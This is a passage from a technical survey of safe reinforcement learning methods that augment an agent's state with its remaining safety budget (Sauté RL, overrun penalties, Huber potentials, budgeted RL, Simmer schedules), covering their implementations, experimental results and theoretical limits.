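| Step | Safety cost | Total so far | Remaining budget | Normalized z |
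|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 8 | 22 | −2 | −0.1 |

With 6 units left, the agent chose a fifth action that used 8. The wrapper does not block that choice. The agent has to learn from earlier penalties that a z of 0.3 is too little in that state.

The pseudocode and the formula for g_n differ in timing. The formula uses z from before the action, so the penalty for an overrun at step 5 would start at step 6, and there would be no penalty if the episode ended after step 5. The pseudocode uses the updated z and applies the penalty at step 5. This matters in short episodes, where an agent could otherwise learn to exceed the budget on its last action.

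OmniSafe (2023), a software library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, also uses the updated z, but its version of Sauté RL differs from the paper in other ways. It treats z = 0 as unsafe, which hardly matters with continuous costs. But a delivery robot with a budget of three crossings could be denied the third, or allowed it only because of a rounding error. When an episode ends, the code also resets z to 1 before attaching it to the final observation. If a time limit ended the episode and the learner estimates the value of the final state, that estimate assumes the agent still has its whole budget.

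Discounting causes a separate problem, because with γ below 1 the normalized z can rise above one. Sootla and colleagues remark that z always lies between zero and one, but an overrun also takes it below zero. If γ = 0.99 and the agent incurs no cost, every step divides z by 0.99, and after 100 steps z is 1/0.99^100, or about 2.7. After 1,000 steps it is about 23,000, which is a bad input for a neural network. This growth is consistent with the discounted limit, since an agent with a discounted budget of 20 that has incurred no cost for 100 steps can incur a cost of 54 in a single step and still meet the limit. A designer who wants to cap the undiscounted total cost should therefore set γ = 1, as Sootla and colleagues did for Sauté RL in all their experiments.

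OmniSafe's code can't run with that setting because it divides by 1 − γ when it converts the user's budget into a discounted one. The conversion assumes that the agent spreads its cost evenly over the episode. For γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes about 2.5. An agent that incurs its costs late in the episode can exceed 25 in total without penalty.

### Experiments on simulated robots

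Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. The first task was to swing a pendulum upright. The agent incurs a safety cost whenever the pendulum is between −25 and 75 degrees from vertical, with the highest cost at 25 degrees, so the task conflicts with staying within the safety budget, which was set at 30.

With the wrapper, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode: PPO, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which restricts how far each update can change the policy, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the budget in some episodes, as did Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds an average limit into each update. The wrapper also worked with two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, though with some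 loss of task performance. One of these was tested on only 25 episodes per policy.

The remaining comparisons used TRPO, partly because its wrapped version lost the least task performance relative to its Lagrangian version, so these results show the method with an algorithm that suited it. On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, TRPO with the wrapper had the best overall results. On Reacher, a robot arm, with a budget of 10, it again stayed within the limit, while the Lagrangian version and CPO did so only on average.

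The hardest tests came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot starts at a random place and has to reach a goal next to an unsafe region, and every step inside the region counts against the safety budget. The simpler "point" robot has 46 state variables and the "car" has 56, mostly from simulated distance sensors. The hazards in these tasks usually appear at random places, but Sootla and colleagues kept them in fixed places because a random layout might leave the robot with no safe route.

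In the Safety Gym tests, some outlier trajectories with the wrapper exceeded the budget. In a few others, the robot stayed safe but did badly at the task, which lowered the average. The competing methods regularly exceeded the budget.

The paper also gives cost figures from the training runs, which allow a closer comparison. PID Lagrangian uses a feedback controller to keep the multiplier steadier, and the CVaR version limits the conditional value at risk:

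| Method | Reacher: mean, 99th percentile | Point: mean, 99th percentile | Car: mean, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 18.15, 19.36 | 16.18, 55.08 | 19.88, 68.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51, 9.12 | 0.19, 0.00 | 0.22, 0.00 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44, 14.85 | 19.21, 55.05 | 16.65, 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.68, 10.94 | 18.24, 59.78 | 13.72, 83.00 |
| CPO | 9.95, 13.18 | 17.92, 58.04 | 16.75, 73.00 |
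| CVaR Lagrangian | 7.81, 17.41 | 0.93, 33.02 | 1.02, 39.00 |

On Reacher, only Sauté TRPO kept its 99th percentile below the budget of 10, and its task score was within 1% of plain TRPO's. For the point robot, Sauté TRPO's average task score was 2.77, compared with 2.89 for plain TRPO and 2.96 for Lagrangian TRPO.

The point robot had a budget of 20, yet with Sauté TRPO it incurred no cost in about 99% of episodes. The mean cost of 0.19 must therefore come from the remaining 1% or so, which averaged about 19 or more per episode. It seems the robot learned to stay out of the unsafe region and occasionally failed badly. An agent with a budget of zero would behave much the same, so this task is weak evidence of how well the agent can ration a budget. The Reacher and pendulum tasks are better evidence.

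Tuning may also have favoured the wrapper in Safety Gym, where Sootla and colleagues searched for good settings for Sauté TRPO but ran plain TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO with defaults. On Reacher and the double pendulum, they tuned the Lagrangian version instead. They also report tuning PID Lagrangian extensively without getting much better results than with the ordinary Lagrangian method. This is unsurprising, since both enforce a limit on the average, and a steadier multiplier doesn't change what that limit allows.

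### What 500 clean episodes can establish

On the pendulum, none of the 500 test episodes exceeded the budget. If the true rate of overruns is p, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent episodes is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.006. So the true rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Sootla and colleagues call the policies safe with probability one, which a sample can't establish.

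Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects. When no patient in a trial had the side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends dividing 3 by the number of patients to get the upper 95% limit on the risk. For 500 episodes, this also gives 0.6%. Showing that a policy overruns less than once in 100,000 episodes would take about 300,000 episodes without an overrun.

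The 0.6% limit applies to the five policies on average. Each policy ran for only 100 episodes, so the limit for any one of them is about 3%. The evidence about the training procedure is even weaker. If 45% of training runs produced a policy that would fail the 100-episode test, the chance that five runs all pass would still be (1 − 0.45)^5, or about 5%. An engineer who trains a sixth policy the same way therefore has to test it separately, using start positions like those it will have in use.

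### Removing the input and varying the penalty

Sootla and colleagues removed Sauté RL's two components, the penalty and the budget input, in turn. Without the penalty, the results in the double-pendulum test described earlier were close to plain TRPO's. Without the budget input, the agent had to act cautiously throughout, like the blind robot at the junction. Its safety cost stayed far below the limit, and its task performance dropped sharply.

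On the single pendulum, however, removing the input did little harm. All the test episodes began near the same position, so the remaining budget at any moment was nearly the same in each, and the agent could infer it from the pendulum's motion. Sootla and colleagues warn that a designer can easily overlook the value of the input for this reason, since it can look useless in tests that always start from one place.

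They also varied n on the double pendulum with a budget of 40:

| n | Mean task reward | 95th percentile of safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 39.45 |

The agent kept the 95th percentile under 40 at every setting, even with n = 0. The task gives a positive reward in this environment, so a reward of zero after an overrun is already a loss. The settings differed in the rare episodes. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of safety outliers, but some returned at the two largest values. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs per step were at most about 1. In theory, a larger n can only bring the problem closer to the almost-sure one, but a network that must fit values of 1 and 100,000 at once will fit the small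 ones badly.

### Changing the budget after training

The budget affects the problem only through the starting value of z, so a designer can change it without retraining. With γ = 1, an agent that has 40 units left faces the same choices whether it started with 40 or started with 60 and spent 20. An agent that has learned to handle having spent 20 of its 60 units has therefore partly learned to handle a starting budget of 40.

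Sootla and colleagues tested this by training policies with a budget of 60 and running them with budgets of 40 and 80. Apart from some outliers, the results resembled those of policies trained for 40 and 80. The researchers then trained other policies with the budget drawn at random from 5 to 100 at the start of each episode. These kept to the limit better than the policies trained only with a budget of 60.

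For a policy trained with d = 60, z = 0.5 means that 30 units of budget remain. To run this policy with a budget of 40, the designer should keep dividing costs by 60 and start z at 40/60, or about 0.67. If the designer instead divided by 40 and started z at 1, the policy would act as if it had 60 units. For a budget of 80, z has to start at 1.33, a value that did not occur in training. Training with budgets drawn from a wide range avoids this extrapolation, provided the divisor stays fixed.

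A policy that accepts many budgets also helps a designer choose one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran a single trained agent with a range of budgets on a car navigation task from Safety Gymnasium, using five seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. The return rose with the budget, and the curve shows how much task performance improves with each extra unit of safety cost allowed.

### Violations during training and extra dimensions

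Sauté RL limits what the finished policy does, but during training the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the safety budget. It therefore has to cause some of the harm it should later avoid. Sootla and colleagues call this a major open problem for safe reinforcement learning and suggest combining their wrapper with other methods. One attempt to address it changes the budget on a schedule during training. To train a physical robot, a designer would need a simulator or a separate safeguard.

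Each additional constraint adds a variable to the state. A robot with one budget for wet floors and another for collisions needs two variables, and if each takes 20 values, a table of states becomes 400 times as large. A neural network doesn't store such a table, but it still needs training data covering enough combinations of the two budgets to learn how to trade one against the other. Sootla and colleagues tested only single constraints and note that a Lagrangian method may need less data.

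Some of that loss looks recoverable. The budget follows a known rule and doesn't affect where the robot moves, so one recorded move is enough to work out what would have happened with any other budget. If the move had a cost of 4, a budget of 16 would have dropped to 12, and a budget of 3 to −1. An algorithm that trains on stored experience could therefore relabel each move with many values of z. Sootla and colleagues suggest using the known update this way but leave it to future work.

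### Minimum safe budgets

If the budget is too small, every policy eventually overruns it, so no amount of training will produce one that meets an almost-sure limit. An agent trained with a large finite penalty mostly learns to delay the overrun, because each step with a negative remaining budget incurs a penalty of n. This behavior is hard to tell apart from that of an agent that hasn't yet solved a feasible problem.

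Castellano and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest workable budget when each step does either no damage or one unit. Let k*(s,a) be the least remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be sure of staying within the limit, given the best choices afterwards. It satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[ \mathbb{1}\{\text{damage possible on the way to } s'\} + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big].$$

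The maximum runs over every possible next state, however unlikely. Suppose a delivery robot can leave its dock by two passages. The right one always crosses one wet patch. The left one is dry and leads to an aisle that is clear 90% of the time, but 10% of the time the aisle is blocked and the only way out crosses two wet patches. The left passage does 0.2 units of damage on average and the right one does 1, but k* is 2 for the left and 1 for the right. A robot with a budget of 1 must therefore go right, and a robot with a budget of 0 has no safe move.

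To find k*, one starts with zero for every state and action and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The starting point matters because adding the same whole number to every k* gives another solution to the equation. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero leads to the right solution. They also prove that the safe policies on the augmented state are exactly those that never take an action whose k* exceeds the remaining budget.

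k* provides information that z lacks, because z reflects only past cost. In the five-step trace, a remaining budget of 6 was alarming only because the next action used 8. An agent trained with Sauté RL has to learn such requirements implicitly through its value function. k* gives them explicitly, so a designer can remove unsafe actions before learning begins.

Calculating k* doesn't require transition probabilities, only knowledge of which transitions can happen. If every possible transition has probability at least μ, then

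$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair are enough to discover all of them with probability 1 − δ. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,430 samples per pair. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state, including ones where the samples do damage. The rarer the worst outcome, the more samples it takes to find it, and a single missed transition can make k* too low.

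### How hard the exact problem is

The best safe policy can be hard to find even when a safe policy is known to exist. For limits that must hold at every step, McMahan and Zhu traced this difficulty to the knapsack problem. Finding any safe policy is manageable with one constraint, because the agent can always aim for the lowest worst-case cost, but they prove that it is NP-hard with two.

A packing example makes this plausible. At each step the agent receives an item and must put it in one of two bags, each of which can carry up to half the total weight. A safe policy exists only if the items can be split into two groups of equal weight, and no known algorithm can check this quickly in every case. Any approximation to the best safe policy must also be safe, so guaranteeing even a rough solution is just as hard.

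McMahan and Zhu avoid this difficulty by letting the policy exceed the budget slightly. Their algorithm rounds accumulated costs down to a coarse grid, which merges many augmented states into one. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy and exceeds the budget by no more than a chosen tolerance. On random knapsack problems with one state and two actions, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate method, with a tolerance of 10%, handled 100 steps in two seconds.

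A designer who can't accept any overrun can run the same algorithm with a slightly smaller budget. The policy is then safe, but it may earn much less reward than the best one, because the best achievable reward can jump as the budget changes. If the only worthwhile action uses 10 units of the budget, cutting the budget from 10 to 9.9 rules it out. The loss was small in the random knapsack problems. Such jumps also cause problems for Sauté RL, because a neural network tends to smooth them out and may overrate an action when z is slightly too low to permit it.

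McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm that approximates the best reward without exceeding the budget. It adds a reward target to the state in place of the accumulated cost, and computes the lowest cost at which the agent can still reach that target. Rounding the targets loses a little reward but leaves the cost exact. With a single almost-sure or anytime constraint, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

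The method needs a known model with finitely many states, so it doesn't replace Sauté RL on a robot with 56 sensor readings. It also doesn't extend to two constraints, where McMahan and Zhu showed that no efficient approximation exists unless P = NP. If an agent keeps failing to stay within two strict budgets, its designer may therefore have no practical way to tell whether the budgets are impossible to meet or the agent was not trained well enough.

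## Choosing the penalty and the budget schedule

An agent that receives its remaining budget will ignore it unless the objective depends on it. Sauté RL's constant penalty creates this dependence for limits that must hold in every episode, but it is stricter than an average limit requires. Other objectives use the same kind of input but give different guarantees. The designer also has to choose the training budget, which can differ from the budget in deployment.

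### Penalizing only the episodes that overrun

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the accumulated cost to the state and charge a price λ for safety cost, but only in episodes that exceed the budget d. If C_t is the cost accumulated before step t, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } C_t + c_t \le d,\\ r_t - \lambda\,(C_t + c_t)/\gamma^t & \text{if } C_t \le d < C_t + c_t,\\ r_t - \lambda\, c_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } C_t > d. \end{cases}$$

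The agent receives no penalty until its total cost exceeds the budget. At that step, the penalty is λ times the total cost so far, and at each later step it is λ times the new cost. With a budget of 20 and costs of 0, 4, 0, 10 and 8, the total reaches 22 at the fifth step, so the penalty there is 22λ. If the fifth cost had been 6, the total would have been exactly 20 and there would have been no penalty.

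Dividing by γ^t cancels the discounting, so an episode with total cost C above d loses λC in all. The agent therefore maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C \cdot \mathbb{1}\{C > d\}\big].$$

The division also makes the reward depend on the step number. When γ is below 1, the original state and the accumulated cost are therefore not quite enough for the Markov property, and the agent should also receive the time. The penalties grow during the episode. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 lowers the reward about 7.5 times as much as one at the start.

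A large enough λ enforces either an average limit or a chance constraint. Let R_max be the best reward with no limit at all, and R_safe the best reward under the almost-sure limit. The best almost-surely safe policy never pays a penalty, so the optimal penalized value is at least R_safe. The reward part of that value is at most R_max, so the penalty part can't exceed the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C \cdot \mathbb{1}\{C > d\}\big] \le \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda}.$$

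Every overrunning episode costs more than d, so the probability of an overrun is at most (R_max − R_safe)/(λd). An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), concludes that the agent overruns with probability at most α if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\text{safe}}}{\alpha d}.$$

For an average limit, αd is replaced by d minus the largest average cost that any policy can incur in episodes that stay within budget. If some policy incurs a cost of exactly d in every episode, this difference is zero and the theorem gives no finite λ.

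At the warehouse junction, with its budget of 10, R_max is 10 and R_safe is 7.5. The formula therefore requires λ ≥ 2.5/(0.05 × 10) = 5 to keep overruns below 5%. The largest average cost within budget is 8.5, so the condition for the average limit is λ ≥ 2.5/1.5, or about 1.67. Both values are larger than necessary. After the expensive aisle, the short exit is worth 10 − 14λ and the long one 5, so any λ above about 0.36 prevents overruns. A designer would rarely know R_max and R_safe in advance and would have to find λ by trial.

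The theorem guarantees that the policy meets the average limit, but not that it earns the most reward possible within that limit. With a penalty above 0.36, the robot earns 7.5, although it could earn 9 within the average limit. With a penalty below 0.36, it always goes short and breaks the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian reward r − λc does worse at this junction. The robot switches from always going short to always going long at λ = 1, and always going long earns 5.

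Jiang and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses among three routes. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The agent must keep its average cost below 4 and take each route at least 10% of the time. When they raised λ from zero, their penalty produced a safe policy at 1.1, while the Lagrangian reward needed 2.6. Both methods arrived at the same policy, which has an average reward of 4. Taking the costly routes in half of the episodes would also meet the limit and would raise the average reward to 5.5.

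A penalty on the average cost can avoid this loss. P3O, for example, applies one only when the average exceeds the limit. At the junction, this penalty would lead the robot to the best mixture, with a reward of 9. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that P3O is exact for a sufficiently large finite coefficient, although the practical version relies on an approximation from samples. However, an environment wrapper can't compute such a penalty step by step, because it depends on many episodes at once.

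Jiang and colleagues also describe two variants of their penalty. If every episode that exceeds the budget loses the same amount, the solution is optimal for a chance constraint. If each of these episodes instead loses λ(C − d), the solution is optimal under a limit on the expected excess over the budget. They call this a CVaR constraint, though CVaR usually means the mean cost of the worst share of episodes. In both variants λ determines the limit, so the designer can't set the limit directly.

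#### Results with the overrun penalty

Jiang and colleagues built the penalty into two standard algorithms and averaged each result over five runs. Safe DQN extends Deep Q-Network, which learns a value for each of a fixed set of actions. Safe SAC extends Soft Actor-Critic and also selects only actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost stays within budget.

In an 8 × 8 grid with 18 pits, the agent could reach its goal by a short, high-cost path or a long, safe one. The average cost had to stay below 2, and each pit added between 1 and 1.5. Safe SAC and Safe DQN both met this limit after about 1,000 episodes and earned similar rewards. Two competing methods, which replace the limit on the whole episode with limits on single decisions, did not keep the average cost below 2.

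On two Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded the limit, and two newer methods met it but earned less.

Safe DQN did badly on other tasks. When the agent had to cross a region with a puddle in the middle, it always met the limit but never reached the goal. It also failed at merging into traffic, which the researchers attribute to the size of the augmented state space.

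They also compared plain SAC, SAC with the cost input and action filter, and the full method, which adds the penalty. In the grid world, only the full method did well. On a simulated highway, SAC with the cost input and action filter was safe but overcautious. Neither test included the penalty without the cost input, so the results don't show how much the input contributed.

λ values of 1, 5 and 10 worked in the grid world, but on the highway only 1 worked well, and larger values led to behaviour close to that under an almost-sure limit. In training, the researchers started λ at 2 and multiplied it by 0.95 whenever every recent episode stayed under budget, down to a floor of 0.1. This rule never raises λ, so it can't correct a starting value that is too low. The researchers acknowledge that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

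### Rewarding changes in a potential

Yu and colleagues use a penalty that the agent can later recover. Their agent runs without episodes and has to keep its long-run average cost below a limit. At each step, g(s,a) is the allowance for that step minus the cost, so it is negative when the agent overspends. The added variable z starts at zero and follows z′ = z − g(s,a), apart from rounding to a grid. It therefore measures accumulated violation, with the opposite sign to a remaining budget, and becomes negative when the agent has underspent overall.

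The reward on the augmented state is

$$\tilde r(s,z,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where Φ is a function that never decreases, called a potential. A step that raises z brings a penalty, and a step that lowers z may bring a bonus. Over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(z_1) - \Phi(z_{T+1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

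The last step of the derivation uses z₁ = 0 and Φ(0) = 0. The total penalty depends only on the violation that remains at the end of the episode, but the agent receives feedback at every time step. With a discount factor γ, the terms would cancel only if the designer subtracted γΦ(z′) instead of Φ(z′).

#### Why the potential is a Huber function

A quadratic potential would penalize large violations heavily, but its slope has no upper limit. Yu and colleagues use a Huber potential, which is zero up to x = 0, then quadratic up to a width W, and linear from there on. Its slope is

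$$\frac{d\Phi}{dx} = \Lambda\,\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(x,0)}{W}\Big).$$

The slope never exceeds Λ, so the adjustment at any step is at most Λ times the change in z. Suppose T = 10,000, W = 100 and Λ = 4, while ordinary rewards are at most 1. One more unit of violation lowers the reward by 0.02 at z = 0, about 2 at z = 50, and 4 at any z above 100. If the quadratic part continued to z = 1,000, one more unit there would lower the reward by about 40. Rewards of that size would make the learner's errors, and the bounds on them, much larger.

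The slope must also become steep enough to deter violations. Yu and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies the limit with a known margin m. One more unit of violation can then add at most 1/m to the reward, and they set Λ to 2/m.

#### A fixed reward in place of a changing multiplier

In the usual Lagrangian method, the learner maximizes r + λg and updates λ between blocks of steps. If λ rises from 1 to 1.5, the reward for one step can change by 0.5, and the value of a 100-step block by as much as 50. Value estimates from the previous block are then wrong even if the learner has a perfect model of the transitions.

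With the potential, the penalty for a violation also rises as violations accumulate, but through z, so the reward function stays fixed. In the same setting, an efficient multiplier method that Yu, Baek and Lee published earlier in 2026 has bounds of order T^(2/3). For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The new algorithm plans with an optimistic estimate of the transitions and limits how far its value estimates can vary between states. With high probability, it satisfies

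$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^* - r_t\big) \le \tilde{O}(\sqrt T), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(-g_t\big) \le \tilde{O}(\sqrt T),$$

where J* is the average reward of the best permitted policy and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The first sum is the regret, the reward lost by comparison with that policy. The second is the net violation, so overspending on one day can be balanced by underspending on another. It gives no protection in a task where a single bad day is unacceptable.

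The bounds also contain the factor S²A, for S states and A actions. Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a chain with eight states and two actions, for 32,000 steps and 10 trials. With T = 32,000 steps, S²A√T is already about 22,900 before other factors, and the regret can't exceed 32,000 under any algorithm, so the experiment is more informative than the theorem at this length.

In the test, the actions that earned reward in the early states worked against the constraint. The new algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than those of the earlier multiplier method. One competitor's violation grew in proportion to the number of steps. Another earned more than the best permitted policy, but only by violating the constraint at a constant rate. The researchers also varied the size of each algorithm's exploration bonus, with three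 trials per setting. With the standard bonus and smaller ones, the new algorithm's regret and violation still grew more slowly than the number of steps, while every competitor failed on one of the two measures at some setting.

These results depend on knowledge that many designers won't have. The states and actions must be finite, and the rewards and costs known and deterministic. The algorithm also needs the safety margin m and two numbers that describe how much long-run reward and cost depend on the starting state. For the test, the researchers calculated these from the true model, which the learner did not have.

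Computation is another obstacle. The grid for z has about 4T^(3/2) values, or 23 million for T = 32,000 steps. A direct implementation takes on the order of S²A·T^(5/2) operations, or about 2 × 10¹³ in the test problem, and a run ten times as long would take over 300 times as many. The potential difference is easy to add to a deep-learning agent, but the guarantee would not apply to that agent.

### Letting the agent allocate its budget

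Under an average limit, an agent can also decide how much budget to reserve for later. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) give the policy a state s and a budget β, and the policy chooses both an ordinary action and the budget β′ for the next step. The budget limits expected future cost, so the agent can choose its next value, which it couldn't do with a running total of past costs.

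The learner estimates future reward and future cost separately. At each step, it looks for the mixture of choices that has the highest expected reward while keeping expected cost within the budget β. If one choice costs 2 and a more rewarding one costs 6, a budget of 3 lets the learner take the second with probability (3 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.25. A single trained model covers a range of limits on average cost.

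This flexibility means that convergence is no longer guaranteed. The ordinary Bellman update brings any two value estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge. Carrara and colleagues prove that their update can move estimates further apart whenever there are at least two actions, although it did converge in their experiments.

One such model performed almost as well as 10 separately trained Lagrangian policies on both a simulated phone dialogue and a two-lane driving task. It stayed within every budget in the dialogue but underestimated cost in the driving task. With a budget of zero, the car still spent about 10% of its time in the oncoming lane.

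### Relaxing the budget during training

None of these objectives specifies which budget to use early in training, when the agent is most likely to do harm. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* proposes Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and raises it in stages to the intended one. The safety state makes this easy because what the agent learns with one budget partly carries over to the next.

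The idea came from observing that strict budgets led to smaller bursts of safety cost early in training. The researchers suspect the agent quickly learns to recognize extremely unsafe actions. They assume the task is solvable at every budget in the schedule, so the first budget can't be below the minimum safe one.

A fixed schedule doesn't change when the agent starts to exceed its budget, so Simmer has two ways of adjusting the budget after each epoch, or round of training.

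#### Adjustment by a PI controller

A proportional-integral (PI) controller reacts to the current error and to the sum of recent errors. Let d_k^ref be the scheduled budget in epoch k, and Ĉ_k the measured cost per episode. For an almost-sure limit, Ĉ_k is the highest cost in any episode, and for an average limit it is the mean. The controller computes

$$e_k = d_k^{\text{ref}} - \hat C_k, \qquad w_k = (1-\tau)w_{k-1} + \tau e_k,$$

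$$u_k = K_p w_k + K_i \sum_{i=k-m}^{k} w_i + K_{aw}(\bar u_{k-1} - u_{k-1}),$$

$$\bar u_k = \text{clip}(u_k, -\delta, \delta), \qquad d_{k+1} = d_k + \bar u_k.$$

Here w is a smoothed error, m sets how many past errors count, and δ caps the change in one epoch. The last term of u_k corrects for earlier capping. Without this term, the sum of errors could keep growing while the cap prevented any response. The formula above follows the explanation in the paper's text rather than its pseudocode, which subtracts a function of the remaining budget instead of the cost and would therefore raise the budget after an overrun.

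For the pendulum, the researchers used K_p = 0.01, K_i = 0.005 and τ = 0.995. Suppose the current and scheduled budgets are both 20 and the measured cost is 26, so the error is −6. If earlier errors in the window sum to −4 and one ignores smoothing and capping, then

$$u_k = 0.01 \times (-6) + 0.005 \times (-10) = -0.11,$$

and the next budget is 19.89. If the cost stayed at 26, the growing sum would bring the budget below 19 after six epochs. The researchers preferred such small gains because larger ones overreacted to single violations.

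#### Adjustment by Q-learning

The other version learns when to move between budgets. It treats a list of budgets as the states of a small decision problem with three actions: lower the budget by one level, keep it or raise it. The reward depends on how the measured cost compares with the current budget, with a tolerance δ:

| Measured cost | Lower | Keep | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above budget by at least δ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
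| Within δ of the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Below budget by at least δ | −1 | 1 | 2 |

If i is the current level, b the action, R its reward from the table and i′ the next level, the update is

$$Q(i,b) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(i,b) + \eta\,\big(R + \max_{b'} Q(i',b')\big),$$

with a learning rate η of 0.05 on the pendulum. The algorithm takes the action with the highest Q 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The designer has to supply the levels but not the times at which to switch. The update has no discount factor, so the Q values can keep growing as long as rewards are positive, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

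### Effects of the input and the schedule

Simmer's experiments let us separate the two effects on the simpler tasks. On the pendulum with an almost-sure limit, the researchers compared both versions of Simmer with PPO in the Sauté wrapper. All three agents had the safety state, so any difference came from the schedule. Both schedules substantially reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the budget, though neither removed the initial burst of violations. The PI version did better than the Q-learning version, but it also followed a timetable. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for this comparison.

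The researchers also trained Lagrangian PPO on the same pendulum with a limit on average cost, using three random seeds and measuring it over 100 episodes. It had trouble converging without the safety state, but with the safety state and a constant budget, its mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Adding the schedule further reduced violations during training, but the violation rate at the final budget of 35 was similar with and without the schedule. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safety state. All versions used the same largely default settings, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning could improve the version without the safety state.

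The static-goal task, in which a large hazard lies between a robot and its goal, gave a similar result. The researchers added the safety state to PID Lagrangian, without a schedule, and compared three runs of this version with three of the original. With the safety state, training was steadier and the resulting policies were safer. They concluded that a schedule may be unnecessary on simple tasks with an average limit.

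The Safety Gym comparison used harder tasks and five runs per method, but it changed both things at once. PID Lagrangian had neither the safety state nor a schedule, and the Simmer version had both. The schedule went from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. At the end of training, the means were:

| Task | Return: Simmer, original | Final cost: Simmer, original | Cost per 100 training steps: Simmer, original |
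|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 25.24, 26.23 | 24.64, 25.55 | 1.77, 2.51 |
| Point, button | 10.36, 10.50 | 24.37, 23.98 | 1.83, 2.56 |
| Point, push | 10.27, 10.50 | 25.93, 23.55 | 1.77, 2.28 |
| Car, goal | 23.97, 27.46 | 25.31, 22.68 | 1.78, 2.55 |
| Car, button | 1.93, 1.09 | 25.95, 24.98 | 1.81, 2.55 |
| Car, push | 8.01, 6.74 | 17.60, 19.41 | 1.44, 2.01 |

Simmer reduced the safety cost during training by between 22% and 30%. Much of this reduction follows from the budgets, because the agents mostly used the budget they had, and Simmer's agents had a smaller one for most of training. If an agent spends equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, its average budget is 17.5 per episode, or 1.75 per 100 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Five of the six Simmer results are close to that figure or below it, while most of the original method's results are close to 2.5, the rate for a constant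 budget of 25.

Simmer's finished policies were no safer than the original's. Their final cost was higher in four of the six tasks, although the paper describes Simmer as generally better on cost. Their return was also lower in four tasks, though the difference was often small compared with the variation. The researchers tuned one gain separately for each method, and the chosen values differed in three tasks.

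The schedule also reduces sample efficiency, as the researchers acknowledge, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies. In Safety Gym, they changed the budget every 200 epochs of 53,248 steps, so the agent trained for about 32 million steps before it reached the intended budget. They also consider some initial violations inevitable for an agent that starts without knowledge of its surroundings. A lower starting budget reduces these violations but doesn't eliminate them.

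## Adding a Lagrange multiplier or a risk level

Most algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training and then discard it. The agent can instead take the multiplier as an input and keep updating it in deployment, which suits tasks with a limit on the long-run average. Limits on the worst outcomes need a different added variable, a cost threshold that decreases during the episode.

### A task that no fixed weighting can specify

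*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

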